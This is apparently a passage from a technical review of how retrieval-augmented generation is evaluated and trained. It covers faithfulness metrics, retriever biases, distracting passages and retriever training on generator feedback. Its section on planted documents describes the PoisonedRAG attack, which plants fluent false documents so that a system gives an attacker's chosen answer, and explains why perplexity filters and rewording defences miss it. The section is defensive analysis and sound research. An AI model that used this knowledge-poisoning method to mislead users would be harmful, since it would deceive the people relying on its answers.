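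Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used DeepEval to compare five retrieval methods on 250 biomedical questions. Faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 for the five methods but 0.978 when the generator received no passages, so a builder who looked only at faithfulness would conclude that the system works best without a retriever. Bal and Puhan explain that an answer has nothing to contradict when the context is empty. Their prompt also told the generator to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents were not enough, and such a reply makes hardly any claims that could fail. That would fit the low relevance of the answers without passages, which scored 0.287, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 with retrieval.

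The faithfulness score was also of little use for choosing between retrieval methods, because it barely changed while the precision of the retrieved passages ranged from 0.671 to 0.852. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

Other systems use a smaller model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues tried four of these models on the claims from their editing test, and none could reliably tell which claims came from memory and which came from the passages. They argue that this is inevitable, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That is a good argument about ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain their result, because they had removed the remembered number from every passage. A checker that compared numbers should have caught every claim that came from memory. It seems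 more likely that the checkers missed a wrong number in text that otherwise matched.

A supported answer can still be false or unhelpful, so a faithfulness score is also a poor measure of answer quality. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared automatic scores with two people's ratings of answers to 96 questions about a telecommunications company's documents. The faithfulness and hallucination scores correlated only weakly with the ratings. Some retrieval scores correlated surprisingly well, but Brabant suspects that they partly reflected how easy each question was. A score that measured only question difficulty would correlate with answer quality but be the same for every system. Brabant therefore recommends testing a metric on at least two systems that answer the same questions.

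Before relying on a faithfulness score, a builder can recompute it for the same answers with the passages removed, and again with passages from unrelated questions. If the score stays high, it isn't measuring whether the passages support the answers.

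## Testing the system with misleading and planted documents

A faithful answer is still wrong if the passage it relies on is misleading, and the way developers train the retriever and generator makes such errors more likely. The retriever gives high scores to passages that resemble the question, whether or not they answer it. The generator tends to treat the passages in its prompt as evidence. In the conflict tests, most models repeated nearly every false statement they received. Neither part checks whether a passage is true or concerns the right museum.

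Passage C in the museum example gives the opening date of a different museum's wing. Nobody wrote it to deceive, but someone who wanted the system to give a wrong date could plant a document that misleads it more reliably. The tests for accidents and attacks are therefore similar. The tester puts a misleading document in the collection or directly in the prompt and counts how often the answer changes.

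### Retrievers that prefer the wrong document

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) tested which features of a document raise its similarity score. The researchers used Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators have marked facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Albert Einstein, "educated at" and the University of Zurich. A template turns the relation into a question about the subject, and the object is the answer. Because the researchers knew which sentence stated each fact, they could move or remove that sentence while controlling the text around it.

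Each test compared two versions of a document for 250 questions. In four of the tests both versions contained the answer, so a good retriever should have had little reason to prefer either:

| Feature | Version that scored higher | Version that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The sentence with the answer, alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Position | The sentence at the start | The sentence at the end |
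| Literal match | The subject's name as the question has it | Another name for the same subject |
| Repetition | Two further sentences that name the subject | Two further sentences that do not |

The researchers measured each preference with a paired *t*-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *d̄* is the average difference between the two scores, *s*_d is the standard deviation of the differences, and *n* is 250. A *t* value beyond ±1.97 is statistically significant. When the question used the short form of a name, Dragon+, one of the stronger retrievers, gave higher scores to documents with the same short form, with a *t* of 16.6. Dividing *t* by the square root of 250 gives 1.05, so the average difference was about as large as the standard deviation, which means the effect was very consistent. The *t* value doesn't show how many places a document would move in a ranking of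 millions.

Length, position and literal match had the strongest effects, and repetition had a weaker one. These features often mattered more than whether the document contained the answer. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the sentence containing the answer with another sentence about the same subject. The Dragon models distinguished the two versions best, but the basic Contriever model, trained without labelled questions, scored the version without the answer higher.

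Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the preference for short documents to dense retrievers compressing a whole document into one vector, which lets unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one. To explain the preference for early text, they cite Coelho and colleagues (2024), who found that it arises in contrastive pre-training and grows with further training on MS MARCO, a commonly used set of search questions.

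The last test combined these features. One document named the subject twice and then added a sentence about it that did not contain the answer. The other had the sentence with the answer in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated article. For example, the answer to a question about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity* was inside a text about a town in Nigeria. Random choice would pick the document with the answer 50% of the time, but six dense retrievers chose it in only 0.4 to 2.4% of cases. ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token instead of one per document, chose it in 7.6% of cases, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model, in 8.0%.

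Those figures describe a worst case. Few real documents contain a single sentence about a video game in a text about a town, and the same retrievers do far better on ordinary questions. On Natural Questions, Dragon+ had a top-ten recall of 0.74 on a collection of 2.7 million passages. The result is more relevant to planted documents than to ordinary search, because attackers look for worst cases.

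Fayyaz and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o one document at a time. When the document contained the answer, GPT-4o-mini was right 88.0% of the time and GPT-4o 93.6%. When it didn't, the models were slightly less accurate than with no document, because they sometimes replied that the document didn't have the information. The researchers also made a version with a false answer added. Every retriever ranked this version above the correct document in every case, and it lowered performance to 34% below the level without documents.

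The 34% drop therefore comes from a document containing a false statement. The retrievers' preferences alone led them to select a useless document, which did little harm to these generators. The test also gave the generator only one document at a time. Most systems supply several, and one of the others might have contained the right answer.

### Distractors, random documents and a failed generalisation

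A retriever often returns the right passage together with several distractors. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) measured how much these distractors reduce accuracy. For 10,000 Natural Questions queries, they gave Llama 2 7B the passage known to contain the answer, then added passages that Contriever had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. Accuracy was 56.4% with the right passage alone, 42.8% with one distractor in front of it, and 37.8% with 18. It was 18.0% when the right passage was in the middle of the 18 distractors.

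The work became famous for its results with passages picked at random from Wikipedia. One random passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 48.6%, but 14 of them raised it to 58.6%, slightly above the score with no extra text. With four retrieved passages and no guarantee that any contained the answer, adding 15 random ones raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%. Sentences made of random words also helped. The researchers suggested that the extra text might keep the model's attention from concentrating too narrowly, and recommended retrieving only a few passages and filling the rest of the prompt with random documents.

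Two years later, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiments and got almost the same numbers. Then they changed the set-up. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens, offered "NO-RES" as a reply when no document held the answer, and didn't use the chat format that the models had learned in training. The program also cut off every answer after 15 tokens. The researchers added the chat format, raised the limit to 100 tokens and simplified the instruction. These are the accuracies, in percent, with the right passage alone and with 14 random documents added:

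| Model | Original set-up, alone | Original set-up, with random documents | Revised set-up, alone | Revised set-up, with random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Under the original set-up, when Llama 3 was given only the right passage, most of its answers were placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by the words of the instruction. Random documents happened to make this failure rarer, so they appeared to help a great deal. Once a revised instruction let the models answer normally, random documents no longer helped any of them. With a second revised instruction, Qwen 2.5 still gained about two points, so the effect hasn't disappeared entirely, but it is a poor reason to fill a prompt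 with random text.

The replication also casts doubt on the 2024 figures on distractors, although Mazuryk and colleagues don't present it that way. They reproduced the harm from distractors only under the original set-up. A better prompt and a longer limit raised Llama 2's accuracy by 20 points with no distractors, so some of the 14 points it lost to a single distractor could have been formatting failures too. Measuring the real harm from distractors requires newer models and a prompt that works.

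### How much one distractor costs

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) provides that evidence for seven open models. The researchers scored irrelevant passages by their distracting effect, the probability that the generator answers instead of abstaining, and called those above 0.8 hard distractors and those below 0.2 weak ones. To ensure the passages were irrelevant, they excluded any that contained the reference answer or that a separate model classified as implying it.

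They then put one distractor next to the right passage for questions from Natural Questions, tried both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the accuracy with the right passage alone, in percent, and the points lost when a distractor joined it:

| Model | Accuracy with the right passage alone | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
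| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points, even though the right passage was in the prompt every time. Larger models were somewhat less affected, but going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family reduced the loss by less than a point. Both kinds of distractor count as irrelevant under any relevance label, so a test that adds "an irrelevant passage" without measuring its effect could show almost no harm or a great deal.

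The same passages tended to distract the different models, and the researchers conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the generator. Utility, by contrast, varied a lot between models in the experiments of Zhang, Bi and colleagues. A plausible reason is that a useful passage has to supply information missing from a model's memory, which differs between models, while a distractor only has to look like an answer.

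Models that agree on the order of passages can still differ greatly in how much a given passage distracts them. One test question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". A distractor passage included the common belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but described it as a misconception. The passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon 3 3B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. The Falcon model named the wrong film even when the right passage was also in the prompt.

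That passage came from a language model, which the researchers used alongside retrieval to build a harder test. The retriever with a reranker supplied the most distracting passage for more questions than any other single method. But for about 48% of questions, one of the other methods found or produced a more distracting one. Testing only with the retriever's own mistakes will therefore miss some of the hardest cases, particularly in a small collection where few documents share a topic.

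### Why a better retriever can return worse distractors

Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of a ranking were, on average, more distracting than those further down, and that adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. Because the reranker reads the question and the passage together, it mistakes fewer irrelevant passages for relevant ones, but those it does mistake are more likely to mislead the generator as well.

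In the museum example, a simple keyword retriever might return passage A, which repeats the question's words but has no date. A better retriever learns that a question about an opening needs a date, so it ranks passage A lower. Passage C, which mentions a date and a new wing, stays near the top. The better retriever makes fewer mistakes, but the wrong passages it still returns look more like answers.

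In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested BM25 and the dense retriever BGE, each with and without a reranker, on three question sets. The pipelines that found more relevant passages also returned more distracting irrelevant ones. With BGE, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages, as measured on Qwen 2.5 7B.

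Whether this cancels the benefit of better retrieval depends on how often the retriever ranks an irrelevant passage first and how often that passage misleads the generator. Suppose a weak retriever ranks an irrelevant passage first on 50 questions out of 100 and misleads the generator on 20% of those, which causes 10 wrong answers. If a strong retriever does so on only 30 questions but misleads the generator on 40% of them, it causes 12. In the experiment, however, better retrieval led to more correct answers. With the top five passages in random order, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 51.0% of questions correctly with BM25, 59.8% with BM25 and the reranker, 68.4% with BGE, and 71.0% with BGE and the reranker. So worse distractors reduce the gain from a better retriever, but these results don't support using a weaker one.

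The paper concludes that retrievers return passages that degrade accuracy on more than 60% of questions, but the measurement shows only that such a passage was among the ten retrieved. When the same researchers placed a hard distractor among five passages in a controlled test, accuracy fell by about six points, so the generator usually still answered correctly.

The same work offers a good explanation of why the order of passages often matters so little in practice. A relevant passage helps most at the start and end of the prompt in controlled tests, but a hard distractor also did the most harm there, with a distracting effect of 36 to 44%, compared with 28 to 34% in the middle. Moving the retriever's top-ranked passages to those positions therefore moves the worst distractors there too. When the researchers tried four deliberate orderings of real search results, none gave significantly different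 results from shuffling.

### Distractors and more recent models

All of these generators are open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and none is newer than 2024. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu et al., 2026) tested three more recent commercial models on whole documents instead of short passages, using 270 human-written questions about 85 long documents. Each prompt contained the source document alone or with two or four others, which were either on the same topic or taken from the distractors of other questions.

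The last point is what makes the test useful. A distractor also makes the prompt longer, and models tend to do worse with longer prompts, so a drop in accuracy could come from either cause. In this test the documents on other topics came from the same pool and were all 10 to 40 pages long, like those on the same topic. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Source alone | Two on other topics | Two on the same topic | Four on other topics | Four on the same topic |
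|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Documents on the same topic lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy by three to four points more than documents on other topics did. The difference was significant when the researchers pooled the results for both numbers of documents (*p* = 0.016). Gemini's accuracy barely changed in any condition, and Grok's fell mainly with four documents on the same topic.

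This test isn't comparable to that of Amiraz and colleagues, who saw losses of up to 11.5 points from a single passage, so the smaller effect isn't evidence of progress. Luo and colleagues chose distractors by topic and rejected any that seemed to contain the answer, but they didn't select the ones most likely to mislead a model. Their documents therefore probably include many weak distractors, which did little harm in the earlier experiments. The median prompt, including the source document, also had 6 to 11% more characters with same-topic documents than with documents on other topics, which could account for part of a small effect. Each result comes from one run. The safest conclusion is that topic still matters by a few points for at least one recent model.

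### Planted documents

Accidental distractors are limited to what people happened to write. Planted documents are put in the collection, or on a website the system searches, so that the retriever will return them and the answer will change. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of this problem that later work can test. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI, and adds a few documents to the collection.

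Such a document has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the retriever ranks it among the passages that go to the generator. The generation condition is that the generator produces the attacker's answer when given the document. These conditions can conflict. Passage A in the museum example meets only the first, because it contains no date. According to Zou and colleagues, an earlier attack by Zhong and colleagues also met only the first, because its strings of random characters were retrieved for all kinds of questions but couldn't make the generator give a chosen answer.

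The success rate is the share of targeted questions that get the attacker's answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,G(Q_i,\, E(Q_i;\, D \cup \Gamma)) = R_i\,\bigr]$$

*Q*ᵢ is one of the *M* targeted questions, and *R*ᵢ is the false answer chosen for it. *D* is the original collection, Γ is the set of planted documents, *E* returns the top passages from *D* and Γ combined, and *G* is the generator's answer. The bracket is 1 if the answer matches *R*ᵢ and 0 otherwise.

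On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded 97% of the time with five planted documents per question in a collection of about 2.7 million texts. This was in the harder of their two settings, where the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever. In both settings, the attacker can't see the collection or use the generator. Five other attacks they tested for comparison had success rates below 70%.

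The size of the collection gave almost no protection. Five documents are about 0.0002% of 2.7 million, but a planted document competes only with the few passages closest to one question. A generator would hardly ever give the attacker's answer by chance, so the overall rate implies that neither condition failed on more than about 3% of the questions.

The 97% rate depends on several assumptions. The attacker has to know roughly what users will ask, since the rate covers only the targeted questions. The attacker also needs a way to add documents to the collection. Anyone can publish a web page, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A firm's private collection is harder to reach, but an employee could plant documents there. The rate also depends on the number of planted documents. If the generator receives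 only five passages, five planted ones could fill the whole prompt and leave nothing to contradict them.

The experiments used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old. More recent evidence suggests that the generation condition hasn't become much harder to meet. In Jeripity Venkata's 2026 tests, recent models usually repeated a single false sentence when nothing else in the prompt contradicted it. Those tests had no retriever, so they don't measure how often a complete attack would succeed. The most relevant evidence on the retrieval condition comes from Fayyaz and colleagues, who found that every retriever they tested scored a document with a false answer higher than the correct one. But the comparison was between only two documents, and the correct one was at a disadvantage.

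### What defences catch and what they cost

Some planted documents contain instructions to the model instead of false facts, an attack known as prompt injection. Detectors can look for these instructions because ordinary documents, such as encyclopedia articles, rarely include directions on how to reply. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies that detected such instructions reliably and with few false alarms. A false statement in ordinary prose lacks this sign, since it differs from a genuine passage only in being untrue.

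This may explain why the defences that Zou and colleagues tried were not enough. One flags text with high perplexity, meaning text that looks unnatural. That should work on random characters, but a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Another rewords text before the system uses it, which does little if the planted document matches the meaning of the question as well as its wording.

Warning the generator about false documents works better on some models than on others. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, telling models that the document contained errors and that they should use their memory instead sharply reduced false answers from the commercial models. But every document in those tests was false, so the tests don't measure how much the warning reduces accuracy when a true document contradicts the model's memory.

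A small calculation shows why that cost matters so much. Let *f* be the share of questions that attackers target, *s* the success rate without a defence, *b* the share of successful attacks that the defence blocks, and *c* the share of ordinary questions that it turns from right to wrong. The defence improves overall accuracy only if

$$f\,s\,b > (1-f)\,c$$

With one targeted question in 1,000, a success rate of 97% and a defence that blocks 90% of the successful attacks, the left side is about 0.0009, so the defence lowers overall accuracy if it spoils more than roughly one ordinary answer in 1,100. It can still be worthwhile, because a planted answer about a medicine or a company's finances can do far more damage than an ordinary mistake. If a planted answer is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the defence is worth having until it spoils almost 9% of ordinary answers. A builder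 therefore needs to measure how any defence affects both planted documents and accuracy with a clean collection, and decide how to weigh the two.

Another option is to require several passages to agree, but five planted documents can all make the same false claim. Counting independent publishers instead of passages makes the attack harder, but it loses facts that only one source reports. Restricting the collection to documents from trusted authors shuts out most outsiders, but it leaves more questions without an answer in the collection. The retriever can then return more accidental distractors, as happened in the AI policy system that Mathur and colleagues built.

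### Separating a retriever fault from a generator fault

A builder can't tell from a single error rate whether to repair the retriever or the generator. Suppose a tester adds one misleading document for each of 100 questions. The retriever returns the misleading document for 60 questions, and the generator repeats its false claim for 45 of those 60. The overall error rate is 45%, the product of a 60% retrieval rate and a 75% generator rate. Halving either rate would halve the total, but the retriever and generator need different repairs.

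For each wrong answer, the tester should look at the passages in the prompt and then at the rest of the collection:

| What the generator received | What the collection contains | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| Only the misleading passage | A correct document | The retriever, which ranked the correct document too low |
| Only the misleading passage | No correct document | The collection, and the generator if it should have abstained |
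| The misleading passage and a correct one | A correct document | The generator, which relied on the wrong passage |
| Neither | Either | The generator's memory, if it gives the same answer with no passages |

Removing the misleading passage and asking the question again is a necessary check in the first three cases. If the answer stays the same, the generator may have learned the false claim in training rather than taken it from the passage.

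An outside auditor of a commercial search assistant usually sees only the answer and its citations, and a citation doesn't prove that the generator used the page. If the same model is available without search, the auditor can still narrow down the cause of a false claim. If the model makes the claim with search turned off, the claim may come from its memory. If it doesn't, the auditor can paste in the cited page next to a reliable one and ask again. If the model now answers correctly, it probably didn't receive the reliable page the first time, which points to the retriever. If it repeats the false claim, it has trouble weighing the two pages. These tests can suggest the cause but not prove it, because the product may run a different version of the model or use a hidden prompt.

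The error rate measured in such an audit depends at least as much on the choice of questions as on the assistant. Questions about false claims already circulating online are a good test of resistance to misinformation, but they produce a much higher error rate than a random sample of user questions. Search results change from day to day, so an auditor who wants to trace the errors later has to save the cited pages along with the answers.

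## Training the retriever on the generator's feedback

If wrong answers come from the retriever, the builder can train it further, but more relevance labels won't teach it which passages help the generator. The builder can measure this directly by taking questions with known answers, running the generator with one passage at a time, and seeing which passages make the right answer more likely. The retriever can then learn from these measurements, which the contrastive loss does not include. The generator usually stays fixed.

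### From answer likelihoods to a training target

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. The retriever returns its top passages for a training question, and a softmax turns their scores into shares.
2. The generator reads the question with one passage at a time, and the program records the answer likelihood for each.
3. The program converts these likelihoods into shares as well, which become the target.
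4. A training step changes the retriever so that its own shares move towards the target.
5. Every few thousand steps, the program encodes the whole collection again and rebuilds the index to match the changed retriever.

The loss in the fourth step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares:

$$L = \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{d} Q(d) \log \frac{Q(d)}{P(d)}$$

*Q*(*d*) is the target share of passage *d*, and *P*(*d*) is the retriever's share. In the museum example, the answer likelihoods were 0.10 for passage A, 0.80 for B and 0.05 for C. Dividing each by their total of 0.95 gives target shares of 0.11, 0.84 and 0.05. The retriever's shares are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The three terms of the sum are −0.17, 1.27 and −0.09, so the divergence is about 1.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

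Training pushes each passage's score up or down by the difference between its two shares, scaled by the step size. The difference is −0.40 for A, +0.66 for B and −0.25 for C. A single step that changed the scores by exactly these amounts would move them from 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 to 1.60, 1.66 and 1.25, putting passage B first. A real step changes the encoder's parameters rather than the scores directly, so it also shifts the scores of passages that played no part in the calculation.

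A contrastive loss with B as the positive would keep lowering the shares of A and C as long as they were above zero. The KL loss stops lowering them once A's reaches 0.11 and C's reaches 0.05. C then ranks below A, which is right because C does more harm.

### REPLUG

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, introduced this procedure for generators that builders can query but not modify. Their training scheme, REPLUG LSR (for "LM-supervised retrieval"), uses ordinary text, so it doesn't need questions with known answers. They took 800,000 stretches of 256 tokens, treated the first half of each as the question and the second half as the answer, and used GPT-3 Curie to score the top 20 passages for each question.

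Their target uses a softmax with a temperature β:

$$Q(d) = \frac{e^{P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid d, x)/\beta}}{\sum_{d'} e^{P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid d', x)/\beta}}$$

Here *P*_LM is the probability of the true continuation *y*, given the text *x* and passage *d*. With the temperature β at 0.1, the value they used, the museum target would give passage B a share of 0.999, almost the same as a single positive label. With β at 1, the shares would be 0.25, 0.51 and 0.24, so the same measurements would give the retriever a much weaker training signal. The formula can't work with raw probabilities for long texts, because the probability of any particular 128 tokens is practically zero with every passage. The scores presumably have to be averages per token.

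REPLUG's loss also reverses the two distributions, as KL(*P* ‖ *Q*). With the target of 0.11, 0.84 and 0.05, the loss is 1.06 instead of 1.01, and training still raises B and lowers the other two. The difference matters when the retriever gives a useful passage far too small a share. If passage B had a share of only 0.01 and A and C had 0.60 and 0.39, the first version of the loss would push B up by 0.83, but REPLUG's would push it up by only 0.06. REPLUG's version mostly lowers bad passages that the retriever already ranks highly, and it is slow to raise good ones from far down the list.

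REPLUG gives the generator one passage at a time, both in training and at answer time. To answer, it averages the resulting predictions, weighted by the retriever's shares. For a one-token answer in the museum example, the average likelihood would be 0.22 with the original shares and 0.69 with the target shares. In most other systems, the generator reads all the passages in one prompt, where a passage can affect the predictions differently than it would alone.

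Training the retriever improved language modelling considerably. On average over eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, passages from the original retriever reduced the number of bits needed to encode a text by 4.7%, and passages from the trained one reduced it by 7.7%. Training improved answers much less. On Natural Questions, Codex scored 40.6% with no retrieval, 44.7% with the original retriever and 45.5% with the trained one. Shi and colleagues report a 12% relative improvement on this dataset, but they compare the trained retriever with no retrieval. Training alone added 0.8 points on Natural Questions, 0.5 on TriviaQA and 0.4 on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

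The training also took a lot of computation. With 64 texts per step for 25,000 steps, scoring 20 passages per text requires about 32 million runs of the generator, unless the program can reuse some results. The researchers also re-encoded their 36 million passages every 3,000 steps.

### Reducing noise in the likelihoods

A likelihood can vary for reasons unrelated to the passage's usefulness. Sandhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) give three causes in *Aligning Dense Retrievers with LLM Utility via Distillation*. People can phrase a right answer in many ways, parallel hardware can produce slightly different numbers from the same calculation, and the likelihood depends on the answer's length. If the reference answer is "14 May 2014", a passage that gives only the month and year could get a poor score even though it would satisfy most users. A builder can check for this by rewording some reference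 answers and measuring the likelihoods again. If the passages' ranking often changes, the retriever would be learning noise.

Their method, Utility-Aligned Embeddings (UAE), first trains a small model to imitate the generator's preferences. This reward model reads the question and a passage together and gives a score *R*. It learns only which of two passages makes the answer more likely, not by how much:

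$$L_{\text{reward}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \delta - (R(q,d_i) - R(q,d_j))\bigr)$$

Passage *d*ᵢ is the better of the two, and the loss is zero once its score exceeds the other's by at least δ. The reward model ordered 70% of pairs correctly on news questions, compared with 50% for guessing. A softmax over the reward model's scores gives the target for the KL loss. The researchers also use the reward model to choose negatives, accepting a passage only if it resembles the question and scores well below the passage with the answer. In the museum example, this rule would probably keep both A and C, which a filter based on similarity would discard.

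Training the dense retriever BGE-Base this way raised the answers' word overlap with reference answers (F1) from 23.9 to 27.0 on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, and from 38.6 to 45.6 on NewsQA. The paper's abstract reports a 17.3% gain on QASPER, but these figures give 13%. Search time stayed at about 9 milliseconds because the search uses neither the reward model nor the generator.

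Those gains look less impressive next to those from rerankers. An off-the-shelf reranker reached 27.4 and 46.5 in 52 and 34 milliseconds, slightly better than the trained retriever and fast enough for most products. A slower reranker, which scores passages by their effect on a language model, reached 32.6 and 47.6 but took about 1.7 seconds. Combining it with the trained retriever gave the best results, 34.0 and 50.5. The test also used only 50 candidate passages per question, and the researchers chose them partly with BGE-Base to include its likely mistakes. This probably makes BGE-Base look worse than it would on a full collection.

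Another way to avoid noisy likelihoods is to have a language model label which passages are useful. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, did this for nearly 500,000 search queries. For each query, Qwen-2.5-32B picked the relevant passages from a pool, wrote an answer from them, and then selected those useful for producing it. It labeled about six passages per query as relevant but only three as useful. The method needs no reference answers, so a firm could apply it to a collection for which it has only user questions.

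Some of these labels will be wrong, so the researchers changed the contrastive loss to accept any of the positives:

$$L = -\log \frac{\sum_{p^+} e^{s(q,p^+)}}{\sum_{p} e^{s(q,p)}}$$

The numerator sums over all positives, and the denominator sums over every passage. The loss can fall even if the retriever gives a bad positive a low score, but it most strongly raises whichever positive already scores highest. If the model had marked both A and B as useful in the museum example, A would go up by 0.22 and B by 0.08. The loss therefore protects against wrongly marked passages that look unlike the question, but not against ones like passage A. It still worked better in the experiments than picking one positive at random.

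On the queries the retriever was trained for, human labels gave the best retrieval, with a mean reciprocal rank of 38.6 out of 100. The language model's labels gave 35.7 and REPLUG-style likelihoods gave 33.8. The quality of Llama-3.1-8B's answers followed the same order. Training on the language model's labels and then on 20% of the human labels gave a score of 38.3. On other datasets, retrievers trained on the language model's labels did best, which may matter more to a builder whose documents are very different from web search results.

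The comparison may be unfair to REPLUG because Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1 throughout their experiments. If they also used that temperature to compute the target from the likelihoods, the target would have been nearly flat, as in the museum calculation with β at 1.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

A passage can raise the likelihood of the right answer without changing what the generator writes. If the right date goes from 0.10 to 0.30 while a wrong date stays at 0.60, the user still gets the wrong date. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train the retriever on whether the generated answer contains the reference answer. In their method, R3, the retriever searches with its latest parameters and learns from the outcomes.

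Writing out an answer for every passage would be slow, so the program does it only once, before training, for the top 100 passages per question. It records the highest likelihood among passages that led to a wrong answer and the lowest among passages that led to a right one. If these are 0.50 and 0.20, a new passage during training counts as positive when its likelihood is above 0.50 and negative when it is below 0.20, and the program discards any passage in between. Passage B, at 0.80, would be positive, and passages A and C would be negative. The program goes down the retriever's current ranking to the first negative, pairs it with a random positive and applies a contrastive loss. The researchers call this reinforcement learning, although the update is ordinary contrastive training with labels that the system produces as it goes.

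They motivate the method by comparing ten existing retrievers, giving Llama-3-8B the top passage from one retriever at a time. For 77% of Natural Questions queries, at least one retriever's passage led to a correct answer, but the best single retriever's passages did so for only 43%. They conclude that the collection already contains most of the necessary knowledge and that retrieval has a lot of room to improve.

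The real room for improvement is smaller than 34 points, because ten different prompts give the generator ten chances to be right. On a set of true-or-false health claims, the same calculation gives 92%, and a generator guessing at random would do at least as well over ten independent attempts. On Natural Questions, at least one of the top ten passages contained the answer for only 66% of queries, so the generator answered at least 11% of queries correctly when none of the passages contained the answer, presumably from memory.

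R3 still produced some of the largest gains of any method here. With one passage in the prompt, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 47.1% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, and from 63.5% to 69.5% on the health claims in PubHealth. Gains on three other datasets ranged from 2.3 to 5.6 points. The largest of these, on Natural Questions, is uncertain because the main results show a rise from 42.2% to 47.8%, but an appendix shows 42.7% to 44.1% for what appears to be the same set-up. Training took less than a day on four GPUs.

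Zhou and Chen also tried the KL loss with the same passages. Accuracy improved at first, then levelled off below that of the contrastive version. They suggest that a retriever that compresses each text into one vector can't reproduce the generator's fine distinctions between passages. It can more easily learn to rank a good passage above a bad one. UAE benefited from a KL loss, but its target came from a reward model that had already smoothed out much of the detail.

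### Passages that are useful only together

All of these methods score one passage at a time, which fails when an answer needs two. Suppose someone asks for the opening date of a wing designed by a certain architect. One passage names the wing and another gives the date. If the likelihood of the answer is 0.10 with neither passage or only one, and 0.80 with both, each passage appears useless when scored alone. Someone building such a system will see improvement on simple questions but none on questions that combine several facts.

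SCARLet, the method in Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, addresses this by removing passages at random from a full prompt. After each removal, the program records a score *z* for the right answer, computed from the generator's outputs before the softmax. It then fits a linear model that divides the credit:

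$$\min_{\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(z_i - \alpha^{T} v_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert^2$$

The vector *v*ᵢ records which passages were in the prompt on trial *i*, and α contains the credit for each passage and a constant term. The λ term keeps the credits from becoming too large when there are few trials. If we simplify the architect question by using likelihoods and no penalty, a fit to all four combinations gives each passage a credit of 0.35. The program then treats high-credit passages as positives and low-credit ones as negatives.

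GPT-4o wrote the training examples for several tasks, such as answering a question or checking a claim, from the same set of passages. Because the tasks share passages, the retriever can't separate them by topic and has to learn what each task requires.

With BGE as the starting retriever and Llama-3-8B as the generator, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 47.0% on HotpotQA, where combining passages matters most. In one example, the passage for the final step of a question moved from eighth place to third, which was high enough to include it in a three-passage prompt. The other results were mixed. The fact-checking score on FEVER fell from 83.5% to 81.3%, and with Qwen2.5-3B as the generator, accuracy on scientific claims fell from 70.6% to 62.3%. Code retrieval also got worse, particularly when training started from a different retriever, Contriever.

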